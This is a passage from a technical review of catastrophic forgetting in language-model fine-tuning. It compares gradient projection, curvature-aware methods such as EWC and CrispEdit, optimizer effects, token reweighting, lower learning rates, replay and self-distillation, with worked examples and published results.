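Most of Slice's gain over plain LoRA on G2, TRACE and Opposite 3 also appears with LoRA-GA, although Pasquali and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The surgery made a large difference only on Opposite 1. On Opposite 2, where the tasks were also chosen to conflict, Slice did much worse than plain LoRA. Slice also caused modest losses on tests of general ability. It takes little enough computation to be worth trying, but these results don't show that surgery at the start can replace projection during training.

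### Selecting data by its gradients

Developers can also reduce gradient conflict by filtering the training data. Before training, they compute a gradient for each candidate example, compare it with a reference gradient, and leave out the examples that conflict most. Training then runs at its normal speed, with no stored gradients or software changes. SAVeR² selects its reasoning examples in a similar way but still projects gradients afterwards.

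Scoring every example takes about as much arithmetic as one pass over the data, so it adds roughly a third to the arithmetic of a three-pass run. The increase in time may be larger, because computing gradients one example at a time uses a chip inefficiently. Memory is less of a problem, because the developer can compare each gradient with the reference immediately and then discard it. Only two gradients have to be in memory at once.

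Selection is cruder than projection because it keeps or rejects a whole example. If an example's gradient is (4, −3) and the reference is (0, 1), projection keeps (4, 0) and most of the progress on the new task, while selection loses all of it. Selection can also reject examples that would do no harm in a batch. Adding an example with gradient (1, 4) to the one above gives a total of (5, 1), which has a positive dot product with the reference. The scores are computed from the model before training, so they can go out of date, as OGPSA's reference gradients did, and updating them takes another pass over the data.

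## Why can a model still forget when every update was projected?

Projection guarantees only that a very small step won't raise the loss on the reference examples. Training steps are larger than that, and curvature can make a loss rise even when a step is perpendicular to its gradient. When a model has already mastered an ability, the reference gradient is close to zero and barely indicates which updates would harm that ability. The optimizer also alters the update after projection. Finally, a few reference gradients can't represent all of the model's abilities, and this is harder to fix than the other three problems, which have remedies.

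### Curvature

The first-order expansion stops at the gradient. The next term is

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ⟨∇L(θ), Δ⟩ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Projection sets the middle term to zero and leaves the last one, which is positive wherever the loss curves upwards along the step.

How quickly this term grows depends on how recently the reference gradient was computed. Suppose the old loss is ½(x² + y²), training starts at (1, 0), and the new task keeps pushing the parameters anticlockwise around the origin. The table shows how much the old loss rises after the parameters have moved a total distance of 1.

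| Steps | Reference recomputed at every step | Reference never recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100 steps of 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

With fresh references, the path follows the circle on which the old loss is constant, and smaller steps keep it closer to the circle. If the reference is stale, the path runs straight to (1, 1) whatever the step size, and the increase in the old loss grows with the square of the distance travelled.

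*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* applies a similar argument to safety. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, the safety loss is ½λy², and training starts at the origin. The fine-tuning gradient there is (−1, 0), so the first step does not change y. But as x grows, the gradient gains a y component. After time t, y is about t²/2 and the safety loss is about λt⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16. The paper proves that the safety loss grows at least this fast early in training under three conditions: safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the fine-tuning gradient starts out nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the training path towards them.

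The theorem describes ordinary gradient descent, although the paper presents it as a flaw in projection methods. In the example, projecting every gradient away from the y direction would keep y at zero. Projection would fail only if the sensitive directions changed during training. The experiments measured how much fine-tuning updates overlapped with sensitive directions, which the researchers estimated from 100 safe answers. They didn't test a projection method. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did little harm, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship between overlap and harm.

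### Vanishing gradients

If the old loss is ½·10·x² and the model is at its minimum, x = 0, the gradient is zero, so no update conflicts with it. But a step of 0.1 raises the loss by ½·10·0.1² = 0.05. The gradient at the new position is 1, so a method like A-GEM would block further movement in that direction, but only after the loss has risen, and it wouldn't reverse the increase. The drift losses in EOUPCT and SafeGrad cause the same delay.

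In practice, the reference gradient comes from a small batch and is rarely exactly zero. Near a minimum, it is mostly noise left over because the individual examples' gradients don't fully cancel. Projecting an unrelated gradient with p entries away from one random direction removes, on average, only 1/p of its squared length, so with billions of parameters the projection barely changes the update.

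Orthogonal Gradient Descent avoids this by storing gradients of the network's outputs. If the output is f, the target is y and the loss is ½(f − y)², the loss gradient is (f − y)∇f. It vanishes once the network fits the target, but ∇f does not. If we write the loss in the example above as ½f², with f = √10·x, the output gradient is √10 everywhere, so the method would block all movement in x.

Output gradients also deal with much of the curvature. Near a good fit, the Hessian is approximately the Gauss–Newton matrix

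G = average over examples of JᵀSJ

where the rows of J are the output gradients and S is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. If a step Δ is perpendicular to every output gradient, then JΔ = 0, and both the first-order term and ½ΔᵀGΔ vanish. Orthogonal Gradient Descent stores only a sample of these gradients, so its protection is partial.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Another approach is to penalise movement according to curvature. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the best-known method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2016. It minimises

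L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θ* is the old solution and Fᵢ is the Fisher information for parameter i, the average squared derivative of the log-probability of an answer. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out the reasoning. The old data makes some parameter settings more probable than others. EWC approximates that distribution with a bell curve centred on θ*, and the negative logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic penalty.

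In the one-parameter example, with F = 10 and λ = 1, the penalty equals the old loss. Its gradient is also zero at x = 0, so EWC doesn't block the first step. But the penalty then pulls the parameter back in proportion to how far it has moved, without needing the old data. If the new task's gradient is a constant −1, x settles at 0.1, where the two gradients cancel.

EWC usually keeps one number per parameter, so its penalty doesn't account for how parameters interact. Suppose the old loss is ½·10·(x + y)². Moving from a minimum by (1, −1) leaves the loss unchanged, while moving by (1, 1) raises it by 20, but EWC adds the same penalty of 10 for both moves.

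The Fisher values can also vanish, as *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to that class's raw score is 0.01, and squaring it gives an estimate of 0.0001. The exact Fisher information averages over all the answers the model might give, including the 1% that are wrong, and comes to 0.99 · 0.01 = 0.0099, or 99 times as large. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), the usual practice is even cruder than squaring the derivatives for the observed answers. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), Fisher values computed after convergence made the penalty about one ten-thousandth of the data loss, so it had no effect. The researchers instead computed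 them at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still large.

EWC's results are uneven. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that weighting the penalty by Fisher information worked significantly better than weighting all parameters equally. But in experiments by Singh and colleagues, EWC did worse than ordinary training, averaging 33.6% against 75.7% on Split MNIST and 75.3% against 80.3% on Permuted MNIST. Garg and colleagues note that EWC is highly sensitive to tuning.

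### Projecting away from sharp directions

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with curvature for model editing, which means changing particular facts in a language model while leaving the rest alone. It computes the Gauss–Newton matrix on reference text, rather than comparing gradients, and removes the part of each update that lies in the matrix's sharpest directions. The method doesn't assume that the model is at a minimum, because it measures damage with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the linear part of the change in loss and so always has a zero gradient at the starting point.

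The full curvature matrix for one 4,096 × 4,096 layer would have 16.8 million rows and as many columns. Ikram and colleagues approximate it with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from gradients at its outputs. They rotate each update into the eigenvectors of the two matrices, set entries to zero where the product of the two eigenvalues is large, and rotate back.

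After 3,000 facts were edited in Llama 3 8B, the model was asked about them in a question-and-answer format. The table shows the share it answered correctly, along with its scores for following instructions (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | Edited facts | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
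| Adam-NSCL, which protects layer inputs | 16.6% | 29.6% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5% | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

CrispEdit learned the most facts and kept nearly all of the model's abilities. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer preserved those abilities just as well without any projection, but its performance fell significantly with 10,000 edits, while CrispEdit's held up.

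### What the optimizer does after projection

As with PCGrad, Adam's rescaling can undo a correct projection. If the reference gradient is (1, 1) and Adam halves the first entry of a projected gradient of (1, −1), the reference loss rises by 0.5η.

Momentum is a running average of past updates. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) points out that an average of permitted vectors is also permitted, so momentum is safe while the protected directions stay fixed. It becomes unsafe when those directions change. Suppose momentum has built up to (1, 0) and the method then starts to protect a behaviour with gradient (−1, 0). At a typical setting, 90% of the momentum carries over, so the next step raises the newly protected loss by 0.9η even if the new gradient is perfectly projected. This can affect any method that refreshes its references.

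Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, also bypasses the projection. It adds a step of −ηλθ, where λ is now the decay strength. If θ = (3, 1) and the reference gradient is (−1, 0), this step raises the reference loss by 3ηλ.

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, measured the effect of the rescaling. They protected the top 99% of the singular directions in a small language model's weight matrices, much as OPLoRA protects the largest ones. They then trained the model on eight examples for 60 steps with Adam. Every version learned the examples almost perfectly. The table shows how much worse each version became at predicting unrelated sentences.

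| What the method projected | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences | Share of the weight change in protected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient | 0.72 | 69% |
| The gradient and Adam's update | 3.28 | 0% |
| Adam's update only | 0.13 | 0% |

Projecting only the gradient let most of the change back into the protected directions. Leakage can't be the whole explanation, because projecting twice leaked nothing and still did 25 times as much damage as projecting only Adam's update. Adam probably caused this damage too. It divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical recent size, so when projection shrinks the gradient, Adam enlarges the steps again. The best design in this toy experiment also did well in full-size models. In Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more, training on science questions reduced general abilities by only about 1%, while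 ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3 models reduced them by 30 to 40 points.

*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this enlargement for methods that remove only a share α of the gradient along a protected direction. Along that direction, projection multiplies the numerator of Adam's update by 1 − α. The denominator is the square root of an average of squared gradients, so it is multiplied by the same factor. The factors cancel, and the model moves as far in the protected direction as it would have without projection. The cancellation is exact only if the protected direction coincides with a single parameter. If α is 1, no gradient remains along that direction for Adam to enlarge.

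Their remedy is to use the projected gradient in the numerator and the original gradient in the denominator. When they trained a 256-million-parameter language model on eight kinds of text in turn, with α = 0.5, the forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with ordinary projection and 9.1 with the remedy. When they kept the remedy's numerator but shrank the denominator by hand, forgetting rose to 10.8, which is good evidence that the denominator was responsible. In a harder test with strongly overlapping successive tasks, the remedy did worse than no protection (14.1 against 13.2). It worked there only when they also weakened the projection as the overlap grew, which lowered the score to 9.4.

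### Projecting in the optimizer's own geometry

The simplest fix is to project the update after rescaling it, as Chavan and colleagues do. *PMOPD* (2026) projects both before and after rescaling. Projecting after rescaling protects the old task but can harm the new one.

The alternative is to build the rescaling into the projection. If the optimizer multiplies its input by a diagonal matrix D, the step against Du leaves the reference loss unchanged when ⟨g_ref, Du⟩ = 0. This vector satisfies that condition:

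u = g − (⟨g_ref, Dg⟩ / ⟨g_ref, Dg_ref⟩) g_ref

The table compares the three orders of operation for a reference gradient of (1, 1), a new gradient of (2, 1), and an optimizer that multiplies the first entry by ¼.

| Method | Step against | Old task's loss | New task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, then rescale | (0.125, −0.5) | +0.375η | +0.25η |
| Rescale, then project | (−0.25, 0.25) | 0 | +0.25η |
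| Project using D, then rescale | (0.2, −0.2) | 0 | −0.2η |

Only the third protects the old task and makes progress on the new one. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to remove chosen knowledge from language models while keeping the rest. Another example is the Fisher-weighted projection of Garg and colleagues, who cite an earlier attempt that did worse because it projected in the ordinary way and rescaled by Fisher information afterwards. These methods treat the rescaling as fixed within each step, and momentum still carries over from earlier steps.

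### Coverage

None of these repairs protects a behaviour that is missing from the reference data. Even when a behaviour is present, a small batch gives only a rough estimate of its gradient. Sun and colleagues therefore describe OGPSA's protection as approximate, limited by noise in the gradients and the delay between refreshes.

Noise in the gradient estimate can make projection much less effective. Suppose the estimate is the true gradient plus perpendicular noise three times as long. The squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so if a new task's gradient directly opposes the true gradient, projecting the new gradient away from the estimate prevents only 10% of the harm. A batch nine times as large would cut the noise to a third and prevent 50%.

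Small reference sets have still worked better than this might suggest. Fifty examples per ability were enough for OGPSA to restore factual recall, and CrispEdit preserved general abilities with about 100 text samples. But the number of protected directions can differ greatly from the number of examples. OGPSA condenses its examples into two directions, while CrispEdit can extract many from each sample because every token provides separate inputs and gradients for every layer. Tests of broad abilities also may not detect the loss of individual facts.

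### When first-order predictions hold

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested the approximation behind projection on individual facts, asking whether measurements from the start of fine-tuning can put an upper bound on the probability that the model will forget a given fact. They did not use projection, but their answer bears on how far we can trust a gradient computed at a single point.

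In most experiments, Su and Zhang taught a model 320 invented associations, then taught it 128 new ones and tracked 64 of the original set. In others, they tracked 64 real facts that the model already knew while training it on false statements about other subjects. They used LoRA and plain gradient descent for 40 or 80 steps, and capped the length of each gradient. For each fact, they recorded the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero at any check during the run.

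To build the first-order model, the researchers took eight directions from the gradients of the facts' margins. They nudged the parameters along each direction at various points in a training run, replayed the rest of the run, and recorded how each margin changed. For new nudges, the predicted and measured changes had correlations between 0.974 and 0.998 in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

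Even so, five predictions about forgetting that they based on this first-order model failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times the largest one for which they had checked the first-order model. Random variation between batches alone moved the parameters about ten times that far in a 40-step run. Su and Zhang also prove that no amount of local information can determine what happens outside the region where it was gathered.

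They therefore aimed for an upper limit on the probability of forgetting. For each fact, let a be the distance between its lowest margin in a trial run and a boundary just above zero. Let V be an estimate of the random variation in the margin, c the largest effect one step can have, and R a measure of how much the fact's response to nudges changes during the run. If R is less than a, the limit is

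exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

For example, with a = 1, R = 0.4, V = 0.04 and c = 0.03, the limit is about 2%. Ignoring R would give 0.005%. Su and Zhang certify a fact as safe if its limit is below 5%.

They tested the limits in 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed, usually with 32 new runs each. The table counts only facts that remained after the trial run.

| Rule | Facts certified | Combinations in which it failed |
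|---|---|---|
| Limit with R set to zero | 81.0% | 14 |
| Full limit | 23.8% | 0 |
| Azuma limit, which assumes the worst possible variation | 17.3% | 0 |

The simplified limit failed on 34 facts, all of which had R at least as large as a. This means that each fact's response to parameter changes had shifted by at least its distance from being forgotten. No fact with R below a was forgotten in any run. First-order models can therefore bound forgetting for facts with a comfortable margin and a stable response, but these made up less than a third of the total. Most of the other facts were also retained, so a large R indicates only a risk of forgetting.

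Su and Zhang noticed this pattern after seeing part of the data, then tested it in 43 new combinations. The full limit held in all of them. The simplified limit failed on only three facts, so the evidence about where failures occur still comes mainly from the earlier data. The mathematical guarantee covers a linear approximation of the margin, and its success on real models is an experimental finding. For a 40-step run, the measurements take about as much compute as 38 complete runs, while simply repeating the run 59 times without losing a fact would certify that fact at the same 5% level.

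The results cover only short runs with plain gradient descent. With Adam, doubling the size of a nudge stopped doubling its effect after about ten steps, so first-order predictions may become inaccurate sooner in ordinary language-model training. This is consistent with OGPSA's need for fresh reference gradients, but Su and Zhang's experiments can't show how often a projected update would fail.

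## Are conflicting gradients the main cause of forgetting, and do simpler remedies work as well?

Conflicting gradients cause forgetting, but they are probably not the main cause of the severe forgetting that many fine-tuning studies report. A lower learning rate often prevents most of it while the model learns almost as much, which would be hard to explain if conflict were the main cause. Replay and training on the model's own answers can also help. Nobody seems to have published a test that tunes both projection and ordinary fine-tuning for learning and retention together, so it is unclear how much projection helps once ordinary fine-tuning is well tuned.

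### Which parameters conflict?

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) split the inner product of two gradients into one term per parameter. They gave multiple-choice questions from four datasets to five Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The questions a model got right became its mastered set, and the ones it got wrong became the new material to teach it. A parameter conflicts if its term in the inner product of the two sets' gradients is negative.

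Typically, 50% to 75% of the parameters conflicted, though the range was 47% to 58% in the three Qwen models. These shares alone are weak evidence, because two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs at about half of the parameters. The sizes of the terms are more informative. For Qwen 7B on MMLU, the conflicting terms added up to −1,242 and the agreeing terms to +710. The total was negative for every model and dataset. The set-up may favour conflict, since every new question requires the model to change its answer. Li and colleagues found only mild conflict among the sources in a pre-training mixture.

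The inner product also helped predict which questions a model would forget. On MMLU, among the mastered questions with a negative inner product, Qwen 7B forgot 36.0% of the most negative third and 0.9% of the third closest to zero. Most other cases showed a similar pattern. But a question that a model only just gets right tends to have a longer gradient, which makes its inner product larger in magnitude. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect how easily the model could lose the answer, rather than how directly the gradients oppose each other.

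Yang and colleagues then froze the conflicting parameters at each step and updated only the others, a method they call CPL. The table shows how many questions Qwen 1.5B learned and forgot. CSQA is a set of common-sense questions.

| Method | MMLU: learned | MMLU: forgotten | CSQA: learned | CSQA: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 168 | 188 | 86 | 163 |
| EWC | 164 | 178 | 97 | 70 |
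| Gradient Projection Memory | 165 | 153 | 83 | 120 |
| OGD | 128 | 6 | 84 | 1 |
| A-GEM | 129 | 4 | 84 | 1 |
| CPL | 168 | 0 | 147 | 0 |

Removing the conflict by projection or freezing almost eliminated forgetting. This is good evidence that conflict caused the forgetting here. However, the methods could use the mastered questions as reference data, so the table doesn't show whether these methods protect anything else.

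CPL learned 25% to 75% more questions than A-GEM on the four datasets. Yang and colleagues attribute this to keeping the parts of the new gradient that agree with the old one, but a single step doesn't support that explanation. Suppose the new gradient is (2, −3) and the old one is (1, 1).

| Step against | New task's loss | Old task's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −3), the original gradient | −13η | +η |
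| (2.5, −2.5), after projection | −12.5η | 0 |
| (2, 0), with the conflicting parameter frozen | −4η | −2η |

Freezing helps the old task but loses most of the progress on the new one. To first order, A-GEM's projection always makes at least as much progress as freezing at the same learning rate, because it finds the harmless vector closest to the original gradient. CPL learned more CSQA questions than unrestricted training did, so some of its lead may come from differences in settings. The study used three learning rates and gives the exact assignments only in its code.

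In a more realistic test, the researchers held out half of the mastered questions. CPL forgot 58% to 82% fewer of the held-out questions than ordinary fine-tuning. It also learned more than replay and forgot fewer of these questions, for example 10.9% against 14.4% on MMLU. This test did not include A-GEM or OGD.

Switching the optimizer from plain gradient descent to Adam also improved the ratio of learning to forgetting more than threefold, without removing any conflicts. Ordinary fine-tuning learned 168 MMLU questions and forgot 188 with plain gradient descent, while with Adam it learned 647 and forgot 203.

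### Does gradient conflict track forgetting over a whole training stage?

In *Geometry Conflict*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 14 academic subjects in turn. They used ordinary fine-tuning, EWC, replay and model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models. After each stage, they checked several possible explanations against the drop in scores on earlier subjects.

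Their own measure compares the directions in which two updates act. If Δ is the change in a layer's weight matrix, ΔᵀΔ records which input directions the change affects and how strongly. For two such matrices, A and B, geometry conflict is

γ = [tr A + tr B − 2 tr((A^½BA^½)^½)] / (tr A + tr B)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The value is 0 if A and B are equal and 1 if the updates affect entirely separate input directions. It has little to do with conflict in the sense of opposing gradients, because Δ and −Δ produce the same matrix. Two updates that exactly cancel each other therefore have a geometry conflict of 0.

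The table shows the absolute rank correlation between each measure and forgetting. A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranks the stages perfectly.

| Measure | All runs | Ordinary fine-tuning | EWC | Replay | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Share of gradient pairs that conflict | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Geometry conflict between tasks | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
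| Geometry conflict with the current model | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Of these measures, geometry conflict with the current model did best across all runs. It compares the task updates with the change the model has already accumulated. It did especially well in the largest model, with a correlation of 0.86. But the paper's full ranking puts the size of the merged update slightly ahead of it, with a correlation of 0.64 across all runs. The confidence intervals are also wide, from 0.36 to 0.74 for geometry conflict with the current model and from 0.07 to 0.56 for gradient conflict.

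Gradient conflict barely tracked forgetting under ordinary fine-tuning, where projection should help most. Under the other three methods, it tracked forgetting better than geometry conflict with the current model did. It also correlated more strongly with the average score on earlier tasks (0.46 against 0.28). Query and key matrices, which control how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, made up 86% of the layers with the most gradient conflict, while geometry conflict was concentrated in the feed-forward layers and the value matrices.

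These correlations don't rule out gradient conflict as a cause. The forgetting happened over a whole stage of training, but a gradient describes only one point in it and can change direction within a few dozen steps. The other measures use the finished update, which reflects the whole stage.

The size of the update is not a reliable explanation either, since its correlation with forgetting changed sign between methods. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used several measures of how far the parameters moved during fine-tuning, and found no noticeable difference between the settings that caused severe forgetting and those that didn't.

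### Forcing a confident model to change its answer

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace forgetting to particular tokens in the training data, which they call confident conflicts. At these tokens, the model's predictions have low entropy, meaning that nearly all the probability is on a few tokens, but the model gives the required token a low probability. For example, the model may be almost certain that the next word is "ball" when the training text has "truncated icosahedron". Confident conflicts are common in text from people or other models but rare in text that the model writes itself.

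They tested the idea by ignoring the loss on tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the decline in general abilities. But filtering tokens can prevent learning. When they dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, Qwen3 4B averaged 65.6% on mathematics, below the 68.3% it scored before training.

Their method, EAFT, reduces the weight of these tokens instead of removing them. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's predictions over the 20 most likely tokens, divided by ln 20 so that the weight lies between 0 and 1. If the model gives 99% to one token and 1% to the required one, the entropy is about 0.056 and the weight about 0.02. The table shows the results of training on 19,000 mathematics solutions, averaged over three runs. The general loss is the drop, in points, in the average score on three tests outside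 mathematics.

| Model | Maths before | Fine-tuning: maths | Fine-tuning: general loss | With KL penalty: maths | With KL penalty: general loss | EAFT: maths | EAFT: general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.3% | 69.4% | 4.6 | 69.0% | 1.5 | 69.3% | 1.0 |
| GLM4 9B | 34.5% | 40.1% | 6.0 | 36.7% | 6.1 | 39.4% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.8% | 66.5% | 3.2 | 53.6% | 3.9 | 65.5% | 1.1 |

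The last row is the most informative because that model learned a lot. EAFT kept nearly all of its gain and cut its loss of general ability by about two-thirds. EAFT was less effective on GLM4, where more than half of the loss remained.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the gradient, which can only be part of the explanation. The derivative of the loss with respect to each token's raw score is that token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the required token. In the example above, these derivatives form a vector of length about 1.40. If the model instead spread the 99% evenly over 99 other tokens, the length would be about 0.99. A confident conflict therefore produces a vector only 1.4 times as long as an uncertain guess with the same probability for the required token. The vector's direction may matter more, because it pushes down one answer that the model strongly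 favoured.

This explanation is compatible with gradient conflict, since lowering the probability of a favoured answer could oppose what the model learned earlier. The study examines the sizes of the gradients but doesn't test whether they oppose the gradients for general abilities.

EAFT is poorly suited to training meant to change a model's confident answers, as Diao and colleagues acknowledge for outdated facts. The same problem could arise in safety training. If a model confidently begins to comply with a harmful request, the first word of the training refusal is a confident conflict, so EAFT would give that word little weight.

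### How much do models forget in practice?

Average scores can hide forgetting, because newly correct answers offset lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's answers to each question before and after post-training. It defines forgetting as the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share whose answers go from wrong to right.

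Lucky guesses inflate both figures. If a question has k options and the model's accuracy is a_before and later a_after, the expected forgetting from guessing alone is

F_chance = ((1 − a_before)/(k − 1)) · (1 − a_after)

The first factor estimates the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the share of wrong answers afterwards. Subtracting F_chance from the observed forgetting gives the corrected figure. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right both before and after training, but 12 answers change from right to wrong and another 12 from wrong to right. The observed forgetting is 12%. Guessing accounts for (0.2/3) · 0.2, or about 1.3%, which leaves 10.7%.

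The correction assumes that the model either always answers a question correctly or picks among the options with equal probability. It doesn't fully account for the randomness in how Harmon and colleagues sampled answers, which could lead even an unchanged model to answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

They compared nearly 30 trained models with the models they were trained from on 12 benchmarks. Most were published models trained in ways that developers use in practice.

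| Kind of training | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest for culture and factual knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training from a base model | Low to moderate, large for culture | Moderate to high in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
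| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed, high with narrow coding data | Mixed |

Most continual-learning studies report far more forgetting than this. Some of this forgetting also wasn't a loss of knowledge. One model trained on code wrapped its answers to ordinary questions in code, so the scoring program had difficulty finding them.

Other fine-tuned models lose much more. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their parents and found that general scores fell by an average of 33.2 points. The damage depends on how developers train the model, and the learning rate is one of the simplest settings to change.

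### A smaller learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned language models on two specialised tasks. In MedCalc, which has about 10,000 training examples, the model does a medical calculation from a patient's notes. In ESCI, which has 49,000, it judges how well a product matches a search. They measured general ability as the average score for following instructions, school mathematics and programming.

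A learning rate of 0.000001 greatly reduced the loss of general ability, usually with similar performance on the new task. Many studies that reported severe forgetting had used rates 5 to 20 times as high. In some cases, though, the lower rate noticeably reduced performance on the new task or didn't fully prevent forgetting.

The table shows results at this low rate on MedCalc, averaged over Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. TALR, the researchers' own method, gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability.

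| Method | MedCalc | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| Penalty on parameter changes | 50.6% | 69.7% |
| Averaging with the original weights | 19.8% | 72.7% |
| LoRA | 18.1% | 49.0% |
| TALR | 50.1% | 71.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning learned the most, but TALR kept 2.5 points more general ability. LoRA's poor score here is not a fair measure of the method, because LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. TALR's advantage depends on the setting, since in the mathematics experiments by Diao and colleagues it caused two of three models to lose more general ability than ordinary fine-tuning did.

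Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of the settings more directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B to call software tools and measuring nine earlier abilities, including programming, mathematics and refusing harmful prompts. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of earlier ability. Most of the forgetting appeared in tests where the model had to write an answer, while scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU stayed fairly stable. Studies that measure general ability only with MMLU may therefore miss much of the forgetting.

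Gradient conflict alone would not produce this result. In the running example, each step lowers task 1's loss by 25η and raises task 2's by 3η, so task 2's loss rises by 0.12 for every unit that task 1's falls, whatever the learning rate. A lower rate would need more steps to make the same progress and would do the same total damage from conflict. It would, however, reduce the harm from curvature, which grows with η². When a lower rate gives nearly the same gain with much less forgetting, much of the original forgetting probably came from steps that were too large. This is only suggestive, because runs with different learning rates pass through different parameter values, where the gradients also differ. Joshi and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

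Lin and colleagues prove a bound with a similar form. If G is the improvement on the new data and λ is the size of each step's change to the model's predictions, the harm to data the model already predicts well is at most

k₁G + k₂G²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first. Both constants grow with the size of the updates on unlikely tokens, so this analysis also connects forgetting to the tokens that Diao and colleagues identified.

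A low learning rate can also greatly reduce how much a model learns. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports results for Qwen3 4B trained in Galician, a language of north-western Spain. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model won 89.0% of comparisons with the original, counting ties as half a win, but lost 14.3 points of general ability. With a small learning rate, it lost only 0.7 points but won only 77.5% of comparisons. With LoRA, which trains fewer parameters, it won 90.5% but still lost 13.4 points.

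### Replay and training on the model's own answers

Replay also works well in language models. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on mathematics and then on programming. Its average over six tests was 75.9% with replay and 70.4% with ordinary sequential training. OPCM, which uses projection to merge separately trained models, reached 72.9%. On the sequence of 14 subjects, OPCM beat replay for the 8-billion-parameter model, 61.9% to 59.6%, and roughly matched it for the largest model. None of the methods in this study, including OPCM, projects the gradient at every training step.

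On-policy training uses text that the model itself has just written. Reinforcement learning works this way, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses answers from people or other models. Joshi and colleagues report that recent studies by Howard Chen, Idan Shenfeld and their colleagues credit on-policy training with preventing forgetting. One method from that work, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), starts from the same example answers as ordinary fine-tuning:

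1. The model writes its own answer to a prompt.
2. A slowly updated copy of the model receives the prompt together with the example answer, and computes probabilities for each token of the model's answer.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

Joshi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for both SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning, choosing the settings with the highest sum of new-task accuracy and average accuracy on earlier abilities. SDFT had one extra setting, so they tried twice as many combinations for it. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B in points.

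| New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: earlier abilities lost | SDFT: gain | SDFT: earlier abilities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Calling software tools | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

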